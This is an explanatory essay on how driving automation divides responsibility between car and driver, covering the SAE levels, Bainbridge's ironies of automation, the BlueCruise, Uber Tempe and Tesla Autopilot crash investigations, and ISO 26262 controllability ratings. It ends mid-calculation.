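# When automated cars and their drivers each rely on the other: handover failures and the gap between expected and actual capability

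## How driving is divided between the car and the human

Automated driving systems use sensors and software to steer a car and control its speed for long stretches of a trip. Many are safe only if a person steps in when the system meets something it cannot handle, so engineers design the car on the assumption that the person will. But after months in which the car has braked and steered without trouble, the driver may come to assume that it always will. When a hazard appears that the designers left to the driver, the driver may then leave it to the car, and people have died in crashes where neither responded.

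Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at night with its automated system on, and another car has stopped in the lane ahead. The designer knows that the system sometimes misses stationary vehicles and counts on the driver to brake for them, but the driver has never seen it miss one and counts on the system. Neither plan is absurd on its own, but together they leave nobody ready to brake if the system misses the stopped car.

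One could call this over-trust on both sides, but only the driver's trust is a belief. The car's is an assumption that engineers built into the design, and the car behaves as though the assumption holds even when it doesn't. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the familiar "levels" of automation, uses "role" to mean what a person is expected to do under the system's design, regardless of what that person actually does. Someone who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control manages the speed therefore still has the role of driver, and the design still depends on that person to drive.

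### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

The standard has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a typically skilled person could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in whether the human or the car watches the road for hazards, and in which of them is the fallback. The fallback must act when the system fails or leaves the conditions its engineers designed it for.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Who must act on the stopped car |
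|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver | The driver | The driver, without waiting for a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | The driver | The system, unless it asks the driver to take over |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system | The system |

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver must watch the road and correct the system at all times. SAE International's reason is that a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events on the road. A stopped car may be one of them, or the system may brake for it nine times in ten, but the driver's duty is the same either way. Automatic emergency braking does not change that duty. The SAE standard does not count it as driving automation because it steps in only for a moment.

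At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions, including watching the road. The driver may look away but must stay able to take over. If the stopped car appears, the system has to detect it and brake. The driver has to take over when the system cannot continue, for instance because the stopped car is part of a crash scene that blocks the road and the system cannot steer round it.

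At Level 4, the system is its own fallback. If it cannot continue, it makes a minimal risk stop, bringing the car to a stable halt, on the hard shoulder if possible. The person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep, since the system does not depend on anything they do.

According to SAE International, a feature's level expresses what the manufacturer intends the system and the human to do, so no set of tests could establish it. The level therefore does not measure how well either of them does it, and many people do not know the scheme well enough to learn even the intention from it. Auto Innovators (2022), the American carmakers' association, wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers over the difference between Level 2 and the levels above it. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, offers the rule of thumb that if you are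 expected to pay attention, you are still driving.

### Announced and unannounced handovers

Engineers design every system below Level 5 for particular roads, speeds, weather and situations, called its operational design domain in the standards. Level 3 and Level 4 systems must detect when they are about to leave this domain, and must not switch on outside it. At Level 2, the driver has to judge this.

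SAE International's standard includes the example of a Level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the system uses its map and follows the car in front instead. If they stay faded for longer, it issues a takeover request, which signals that the driver must resume driving. The system then keeps driving for "at least several seconds" so that the driver can put down anything they were holding, look up and work out what is going on.

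In this announced handover, the driver has to be ready to notice an alert. In the standard's example, a person can hear a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. Similarly, a Level 3 driver has to notice the car's request to take over, while a Level 2 driver has to keep watching the road for problems.

Level 2 drivers have to watch the road because the system may not warn them of a problem. A silent failure is a failure or limit that the system does not announce, so only a watching driver can catch it. If the system does not register a stopped car on a motorway at night, it holds its speed and the dashboard doesn't change, so the driver can detect the problem only by watching the road. By SAE International's definition, the system may not even have failed, because the definition excludes passing lapses that come from a Level 2 system's inherent design limits. An engineer can therefore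 truthfully describe as normal operation what the driver experiences as the car failing to brake.

The levels don't separate the two kinds of handover completely. Level 2 systems do give some warnings, though the driver cannot count on getting one. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues recorded two "take over immediately" alerts during test drives in a Tesla running Autopilot. A Level 3 driver must also respond to some problems without any request, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side.

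A Level 3 system can request a takeover only if it detects that it has reached a limit. If it misses a stopped car altogether, it issues no request, and the driver is allowed to be looking at something else. A Level 2 driver might catch this silent failure, but at Level 3 no one is assigned to. A Level 3 system must therefore be much better at detecting hazards and its own limits than a Level 2 system that drives the same road equally smoothly.

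Even an announced handover can end with nobody driving. Inagaki (2018), in *レベル 3 の自動運転* ("Level 3 automated driving"), examined the 2016 edition of the standard. A Level 3 design assumes that the driver will notice the request promptly, understand the situation and take over, so the system switches itself off a set time after the request. If the driver missed the alert, or heard it but is still working out what to do, the system switches off anyway, and neither the system nor the driver is controlling the car. Inagaki and Sheridan (2018), in *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition*, treated this as a flaw in the definition and proposed two ways to fix it.

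The 2021 edition describes a backup for this case, in which the vehicle brings itself to a controlled stop in its path if the driver does not respond for a prolonged period. This is far better than a car with no one in control, although on a motorway at night it leaves another stopped car in a live lane. The scheme still assigns the driver the fallback role, and SAE International notes that this applies even to a Level 3 driver who has improperly fallen asleep.

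Overreliance means depending on a system beyond what it can do, so whether an act counts as overreliance depends on the level of automation. Reading messages while the car approaches the stopped vehicle is overreliance at Level 2 but permitted at Level 3, and sleeping is overreliance at Level 3 but harmless at Level 4. Banks and colleagues describe the problem in terms of roles. A person can be driving, monitoring or not driving, and a Level 2 system is safe only while the person switches between driving and monitoring. They worry that a Level 2 system that seems reliable draws people into the third role.

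### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument is older than automated cars. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set it out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using process plants and some examples from flight decks. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define the term more sharply as a solution that increases the problem.

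She starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to remove that operator from the system. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" assigned without regard to what people do well. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by specialists in how people work with automation, calls this "leftover allocation" and treats Level 2 driving as the textbook case. Engineers automated steering and speed because they could, and left the driver to notice unusual things in the road because that was harder to automate.

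The leftover tasks are also the hard ones. An operator takes over when something has gone wrong, which Bainbridge argued calls for more skill than usual and a lighter workload than usual. Meanwhile the automation has been removing what the operator would need:

- Manual skill fades without use, above all the fine timing of control actions. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the process like a beginner, overcorrecting and then correcting the overcorrection.
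- Knowledge of how the process behaves develops through using it and seeing the results. Classroom instruction is a poor substitute.
- A sense of what the process is doing right now takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. Someone who has to act at once acts on minimal information.
- Attention runs out. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

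A person who has stopped controlling a system moment to moment performs worse on taking back control than someone who had been in control throughout. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. According to Communications of the ACM, the supervising driver has too little to do for long periods and then far too much at once, and can be out of the loop in practice while officially still in it.

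Bainbridge ran no experiment but reasoned from other people's studies, mostly of industrial operators and pilots, so her points may not all apply equally to driving. The half-hour limit may apply less strongly because a motorway offers more to look at than a dial that never moves. The loss of manual skill may also apply less strongly, because many drivers still steer by hand on other roads. The point about current information seems to apply more strongly, if anything, because the operators often had minutes to respond, while a car at 120 km/h covers 100 metres in three seconds. A driver who looks up from a phone has to find the stopped car, judge that it is not moving, check the next lane and choose between braking and steering.

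She held that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Applied literally, this rule would forbid relying on a driver to respond to the stopped car unless the driver was already watching the road. A defender of Level 2 can reply that its driver is already watching. That is true by definition, but most of the case for or against Level 2 depends on whether people in real cars do keep watching, which is an empirical question.

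Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend is beyond control by the time anyone can see it. She argued that automation supervised by a human "should fail obviously", although engineers often praise systems that degrade gracefully.

The double assumption comes up only briefly, near the end, in a discussion of computers that share an operator's workload. The operator must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the two will have the same trouble as a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what. Communications of the ACM illustrates this with a thought experiment. Only your teammate has the instructions for a job. All you know is that your teammate may have to stop without notice, that you must then finish the job immediately, and that any failure will be entirely your fault.

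Under the standard, the driver is always responsible at Level 2. But a clear written allocation helps only if the driver knows it, believes it and is able to act on it, and each good journey gives the driver another reason to stop believing it. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training the human. The operators she wrote about could practise on a simulator, but the buyer of a Level 2 car will typically have had no such practice before encountering a stopped car at night.

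## Crashes in which neither the car nor the driver acted

In early 2024, two Fords running BlueCruise hit stopped cars on dark motorways just over a week apart, killing three people. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. In both crashes, neither the car nor the driver braked or steered before the impact.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the most detailed account of both crashes. The NTSB, which investigates serious transport accidents, had earlier reconstructed a 2018 crash involving an Uber test car, and the US vehicle safety regulator has examined hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. In each case we can work out what the engineers had left to the driver and, with less certainty, what the driver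 was leaving to the car.

### Ford BlueCruise in San Antonio and Philadelphia

BlueCruise combines a function that keeps the car in its lane with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind slower traffic. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). "Stationary" means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving, so it includes a car that broke down ten minutes earlier but not one that brakes to a halt while the sensors are tracking it. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design because the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars, and needless braking disrupts surrounding traffic.

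Hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph, though, so between 65 and 80 mph drivers could have both hands in their laps while the cruise control would not slow down for a stopped car. The speed limit on the San Antonio motorway was 70 mph, so a driver could be in that range without speeding.

The Fords also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system without the 65 mph cut-off. It braked only when the camera and radar data together indicated a hazard at the system's highest confidence level. Ford's representatives told the NTSB they would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach that level when approaching a stationary car at high speed, at night, with other vehicles manoeuvring nearby. They attributed this to the limits of the industry's sensors, and said Ford's approach to false detections was consistent with that of other carmakers.

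So in these conditions Ford was counting on the driver alone. It told drivers in the owner's manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times and warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system. It did not tell them that above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow down for a stationary vehicle.

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home from San Antonio to Houston with BlueCruise on, following the car's navigation to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. A Honda was stopped in the centre lane ahead, probably with some of its rear lights on. The road was straight, dry and lit, and he had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it.

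The Ford's driver monitoring system warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the centre screen and glanced at the road three times, the last time for 0.2 seconds. His car hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and the Honda's driver died. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

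The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation display, and it traced that distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It said that the inability of Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

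At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Ford running BlueCruise hit a Hyundai Elantra on a motorway in Philadelphia. The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had pulled up behind a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane, to help its driver. The Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car, both died.

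The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver, who was 23, had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, against a legal limit of 0.08 in Pennsylvania. A blood test also detected cannabis. A photograph that the car took two seconds before the impact shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. Because the object was in her forward line of sight, the monitoring system registered her as watching the road. She told police that the car had been in "auto drive".

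In this crash, the NTSB said the probable cause was the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely by the phone. It linked the distraction to the driver's overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of the system. Speed also contributed, as did Ford's failure to tie its speed-limiting function properly to BlueCruise, which allowed the car to travel 27 mph over the limit.

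The recorded data do not support blaming either crash on the 65 mph rule. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered a moving vehicle about two seconds before impact, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had swerved around the stopped cars. For more than a second after that, they registered no vehicle ahead. They picked up a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 15 metres and with a confidence level of zero. No cruise control could have stopped the car from there, even without the rule. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected stored nothing about the crash, perhaps because it lost power. The rule reflects what Ford had decided to leave to the driver, but Ford's sensors may have failed before the rule could make any difference.

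The finding of overreliance is also an inference, since the NTSB could not interview either driver. It is reasonable in San Antonio, where the driver knew the system and kept looking at the screen despite two warnings in half a minute. But people also look at navigation screens in cars without automation, and the investigation could not establish what he would have done in one. The inference is weaker in Philadelphia, because the NTSB did not know how familiar the driver was with BlueCruise, and someone with that much alcohol in her blood might have hit the Elantra in any car.

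What happened to the drivers just ahead suggests that an attentive driver could have avoided the crashes, though not easily in Philadelphia. The driver who changed lanes in San Antonio said she did so faster than usual but without jerking the car. In Philadelphia, the Genesis driver avoided the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB calculated that the road layout there would let a driver see the Elantra for about five seconds before reaching it at the Ford's speed, and for nearly eight at the speed limit, but the Genesis may have blocked part of that view.

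Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post the driver had written on an online forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Its data collection did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems to the regulator, including three fatal ones, and the NTSB thinks the national figures are probably incomplete. A carmaker that relies on drivers to catch what its system misses needs a better way to find out how often they fail to do so.

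### Uber's test car in Tempe

The Ford drivers were private motorists, but Uber employed professional operators to sit behind the wheel of the self-driving car it was testing on public roads in 2018. They had at least three weeks of training. Uber told them to watch the road, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

On 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. She was crossing away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes the car's own record of what its software made of her:

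| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
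| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; delay ends, alert sounds, gradual slowing planned |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, but stopped using the previous positions whenever it changed the object's type. It therefore treated someone walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

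Uber's engineers had also programmed the software to hold off braking for one second when avoiding a collision would take harder braking than a set limit. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it would brake as hard as the limit allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

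The delay makes sense only if the operator has already noticed the hazard. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car gave no signal when the delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. The car was already slowing for a planned right turn and hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had these switch off whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was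 testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might avoid fewer collisions in practice. Still, Uber had disabled protection that might well have saved her, and relied on the operator instead.

The operator was looking down. Her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone. She looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. The last glance began six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data show no interaction around that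 time.

About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted her that it was about to disengage, and she had taken control within three seconds. She could evidently respond to an announced handover that evening, but to avoid hitting Herzberg she would have had to notice the danger herself.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague standing where Herzberg had been, and could see the colleague from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there, which made the colleague easier to notice than Herzberg would have been. But the operator had an unobstructed view for the whole 5.6 seconds, and the street lighting was good enough to show a pedestrian's movements.

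Uber's engineers did not prepare the software for jaywalkers and left them to the operator, even though the company knew that operators would encounter them. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operators' training included exercises with jaywalking pedestrians. Relying on trained operators could have been a sensible precaution while the software was still in development, if Uber had made sure that they were watching.

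Uber had reasons to doubt that its operators were paying attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed in-car videos and caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. Managers usually checked a video only after someone had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed videos of the operator in the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award. Until the autumn of 2017, a second person in the car had logged events on a laptop. Uber then removed that person and gave the logging to the operator.

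As in the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB attributed the crash primarily to the person behind the wheel. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

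### Tesla Autopilot

An investigation of a single crash can show how someone's eyes moved in the last few seconds, but not whether such crashes form a pattern. In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in which it looked for a pattern. When NHTSA expanded the investigation in 2022, it proposed to examine whether Autopilot was adding to the risk of human error by undermining the driver's supervision.

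Some of the early cases closely resembled the later BlueCruise crashes. According to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*, footage showed emergency workers and their vehicles in view for an average of eight seconds before Teslas hit them. In 11 crashes, drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the collision, and four gave none at all.

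NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing document, its investigators reported on 956 crashes. They set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was unrelated. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
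- In 111, the driver switched off Autopilot's steering without meaning to, and the car left the road.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as on wet roads.

In its investigation of Tesla Autopilot, NHTSA found at least 13 crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role. In 78 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*.

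The frontal collisions are the closest match to San Antonio. The accidental switch-offs left nobody steering for a different reason. The system had already returned the steering to the driver, who presumably still thought the car was doing it.

According to NHTSA, Autopilot was easy to switch on and controlled enough of the driving to give drivers confidence, but its checks on whether they were paying attention were weak. The investigators wrote that this created a "critical safety gap between drivers' expectations" of the system and its true capabilities, and that the gap "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Calling the misuse foreseeable means that Tesla should have designed for it and could not treat it simply as the driver's failing.

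The crash counts alone can't establish how dangerous Autopilot is. The investigation covered about two million cars, but the closing document does not compare their crashes with the distance driven on Autopilot or with crashes in similar cars without it. It also leaves out every case in which the driver braked in time. NHTSA mostly inferred what drivers expected from how they behaved, but a driver who does nothing for five seconds may be trusting the car to brake or may not have looked up. Still, the counts make it hard to treat these crashes as isolated cases of recklessness, particularly as NHTSA found the pattern across every Tesla model and hardware version.

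Tesla classifies Autopilot as Level 2, which means the driver must watch the road. In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot. Its filing said the system's controls "may be insufficient" to prevent misuse, while NHTSA concluded more firmly that they did not sufficiently ensure that drivers paid attention. The remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about whether the system was on, but drivers still had to watch the road. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened a review, RQ24009, of whether the remedy was effective.

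### Who got the blame

When the NTSB, in its probable cause, lists a driver's inattention first and a company's design second, it is describing how the accident came about. It does not assign fault, and US law prohibits anyone from using its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. In its announcement of the BlueCruise findings, the NTSB (2026) emphasised the drivers' overreliance, but its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, addressed her call for action to manufacturers and federal regulators.

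In the Tempe case, prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly reached a settlement after Herzberg's death, according to Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that he alone was at fault because he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. In August 2025, a Florida jury found him about two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It ordered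 Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that after accidents like these, the human in an automated system often takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her view, the human protects the technology in a similar way, so the company and its design are blamed less than they should be.

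The Tempe case fits this in some ways. Uber's engineers wrote the software that lost track of Herzberg and added the one-second delay. The company switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, took the second person out of the car and seldom checked its videos of operators. The operator made none of these decisions, but she was the only person convicted.

But she did literally have control. The brake pedal worked, she had a clear view, and she had accepted a job that was mostly watching the road. Bainbridge's point about the limits of vigilance is a good reason to forgive someone whose attention drifts in the last minutes of a dull shift, but a much weaker excuse for streaming a television programme on a public road, against an explicit company rule. The Philadelphia driver had even less of an excuse, because she did not need to know how BlueCruise worked to know that drink-driving is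 dangerous in any car.

San Antonio is the harder case, and I think it is where Elish's argument has most force.

The driver was sober and was using the car's screen to find a charger. Ford had never told him that at his speed the cruise control would not slow down for a stationary car. Someone who wants to hold him responsible could argue that he didn't need to know this, because Ford had told him to watch the road at all times, the car had warned him twice in half a minute, and a driver who watches the road is safe whatever the cruise control does. That argument depends on whether it is reasonable to expect people to watch the road for hours in a car that encourages them to take their hands off the wheel.

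There is also a practical case for holding drivers responsible. If they knew the manufacturer would always pay, they would have one less reason to watch the road, and nobody else can brake. However, the threat of punishment can't add much incentive for someone who already risks a collision at 75 mph by not watching the road. Companies may respond to liability more readily, because they can weigh the risk in advance and change every car at once.

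The driver and the company can both be at fault, as the Florida jury found when it split the blame between them. Blaming the driver is a problem mainly when it becomes a reason to leave the design unchanged. Uber did make changes after the Tempe crash. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second delay, put a second person back in the car and found a way to run Volvo's emergency braking alongside its own system.

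## How designers come to count on the driver

Ford's engineers knew that their cruise control would not slow for a stationary car if the driver was going faster than 65 mph, and Uber's engineers made their car wait a second before braking hard. Both choices were deliberate, and the reasoning behind them is common in the industry. Car engineers have a formal procedure for estimating how many drivers would cope if a function failed, and if most would, they may build that function to a less demanding standard. They also have to decide how strong the evidence of a hazard must be before the car brakes by itself, and it is tempting to require strong evidence when a driver is there to catch what the car misses.

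### Rating a fault by what drivers could do about it

The procedure comes from ISO 26262, an international standard for safety-related electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, as the standard is formally titled, applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Engineers take a possible malfunction, such as lane centring that cuts out without warning, and work through the driving situations in which it could happen. For each situation they rate:

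- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure, from E0 to E4, meaning how likely the car is to be in that situation
- controllability, from C0 to C3, meaning how likely the driver or other people nearby are to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

A lookup table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Some combinations of ratings need only ordinary quality management. The most demanding result across all the situations applies. At level D, the hardware should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours of operation.

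The controllability classes have percentages attached. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard's guidance on C2, under which at least 90 per cent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. For C1 the figure is 99 per cent, and C3 covers anything below 90. If a malfunction could kill someone (S3) in an everyday situation (E4), the required level depends entirely on this estimate:

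| Drivers assumed able to avoid harm | Controllability class | Required integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Under 90% | C3 | D |
| 90% to 99% | C2 | C |
| 99% or more | C1 | B |

This logic is reasonable, because a fault that one driver in a hundred cannot handle will hurt fewer people than an equally common fault that one in five cannot handle. Engineers can therefore tolerate the first fault more often. A low level can mean that the engineers expect a human to prevent the crash, even if that crash would be severe. Aircraft designers similarly make assumptions about how quickly pilots will react.

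Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) showed how much depends on the expectation that the driver will take over in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, part of an NHTSA-supported project at the US transport department's Volpe Center. A Level 2 driver is by definition ready to take over at once, but the researchers doubted that this would always be true. They therefore rated the system's hazards twice, first with an attentive driver and then with an inattentive one.

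Four of the five hazards went from B to D, including the sudden loss of lane centring and a muddled transfer of control between the car and the driver. The fifth, in which the system steers the car out of its lane, was already at D, presumably because even an attentive driver might not correct it in time.

The researchers had changed nothing about the car between the two ratings, but the second rating would require a different design. If the driver is attentive, a lane-centring system can respond to an internal fault by switching off immediately. If the driver may be looking at a phone, the system has to keep steering while it alerts them, so it may need a spare controller or power supply. A spare controller is of little use if the only steering motor has failed, so the stricter requirement can extend to parts that engineers originally designed for a car steered by a human.

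Under the standard, assessors also assume a driver in good condition, neither drowsy nor affected by drink. An estimate of how many people could cope would therefore not have counted the driver in the Philadelphia crash. Assessors can also influence the result by dividing situations more finely. "Motorway at night" is common, but "wet motorway bend at night with a lorry alongside" is rare, and rarer situations get lower exposure ratings. Splitting one common dangerous situation into a dozen rare ones could therefore lower the required level without making anyone safer.

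### Twenty drivers out of twenty

Before a car goes on sale, there are no records of how many of its drivers cope with a fault. The *Code of Practice* from RESPONSE 3, a project funded by the European Commission, gave manufacturers a way to find out for driver assistance systems. Companies apply it voluntarily.

In the code's example, a manufacturer recruits ordinary drivers with no special knowledge of the system, exposes each of them to the malfunction and records whether they avoid the crash. To support a C2 rating, it needs at least 20 valid runs, and all 20 drivers have to succeed.

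A perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that only 85 per cent of all drivers could cope. Each test driver then has a 0.85 chance of succeeding, and the chance of 20 successes in a row is

0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04.

If 85 per cent of drivers or fewer could cope, a perfect score would be unlikely, so a manufacturer that gets one can rule out that range with 95 per cent confidence. It can't rule out 88 or 89 per cent. Even if exactly 90 per cent of drivers could cope, a perfect score would turn up about 12 times in 100. The test therefore supports a figure of about 85 per cent, which the code accepts as sufficient for C2 even though C2 begins at 90.

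The number of successes in a row needed to support a higher share at 95 per cent confidence is the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of the share, rounded up. This gives 29 for a share of 90 per cent and 299 for 99 per cent, the threshold for C1.

A 299-driver test would also fail most of the designs that deserve to pass. If exactly 99 per cent of drivers could cope, all 299 would succeed in only about 5 per cent of tests. Even a design that 99.9 per cent of drivers could handle would fail about one test in four. According to the code, proving C1 this way takes too much effort, and manufacturers commonly rely on expert judgement to choose between C1 and C2. For the most severe hazards in everyday driving, that choice determines whether the function needs level B or level C.

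Testing more drivers would narrow the statistical uncertainty, but the result would still apply only to drivers in the same state as those tested. Someone who has just joined a trial in an unfamiliar car is probably alert, while the owner of a Level 2 car may meet the same fault after an uneventful hour. Brewer and colleagues cite simulator studies in which drivers took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving than when driving manually. At 120 km/h, a car travels 27 to 50 metres in that extra time.

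A small amount of inattention can change the rating. In an invented example, 97 per cent of drivers can handle a fault when they are watching the road, but only 40 per cent can when they are looking elsewhere. If drivers look elsewhere for a fifth of the time, the overall share who can handle the fault is 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 40, or about 86 per cent. A test on alert drivers would point to C2, although the fault would belong in C3 in daily use.

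Tests can also underestimate how well owners would respond, because a new recruit has never seen the system make a mistake, while an owner may know that it tends to lose the lane at a particular exit and be ready for it. Testers could make the test much closer to real use by letting people drive with the automation for an hour before triggering the fault. But each person can be surprised only once, so testing one fault in one version of the system on 299 people would take about 300 hours of driving, and the manufacturer might have to start again after a redesign.

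### Fifty false alarms for each stopped car

A controllability rating concerns what happens when something breaks. Drivers also have to handle hazards when the car is working properly, because a car that braked for every possible obstacle would be unbearable to drive.

Take another invented example. In 100,000 miles of motorway driving, a car meets one vehicle stopped in its lane and passes 500,000 harmless objects, such as signs, bridges and parked cars, or about five per mile. Its software is very good and mistakes only one harmless object in 10,000 for a stopped vehicle. That still produces

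500,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50

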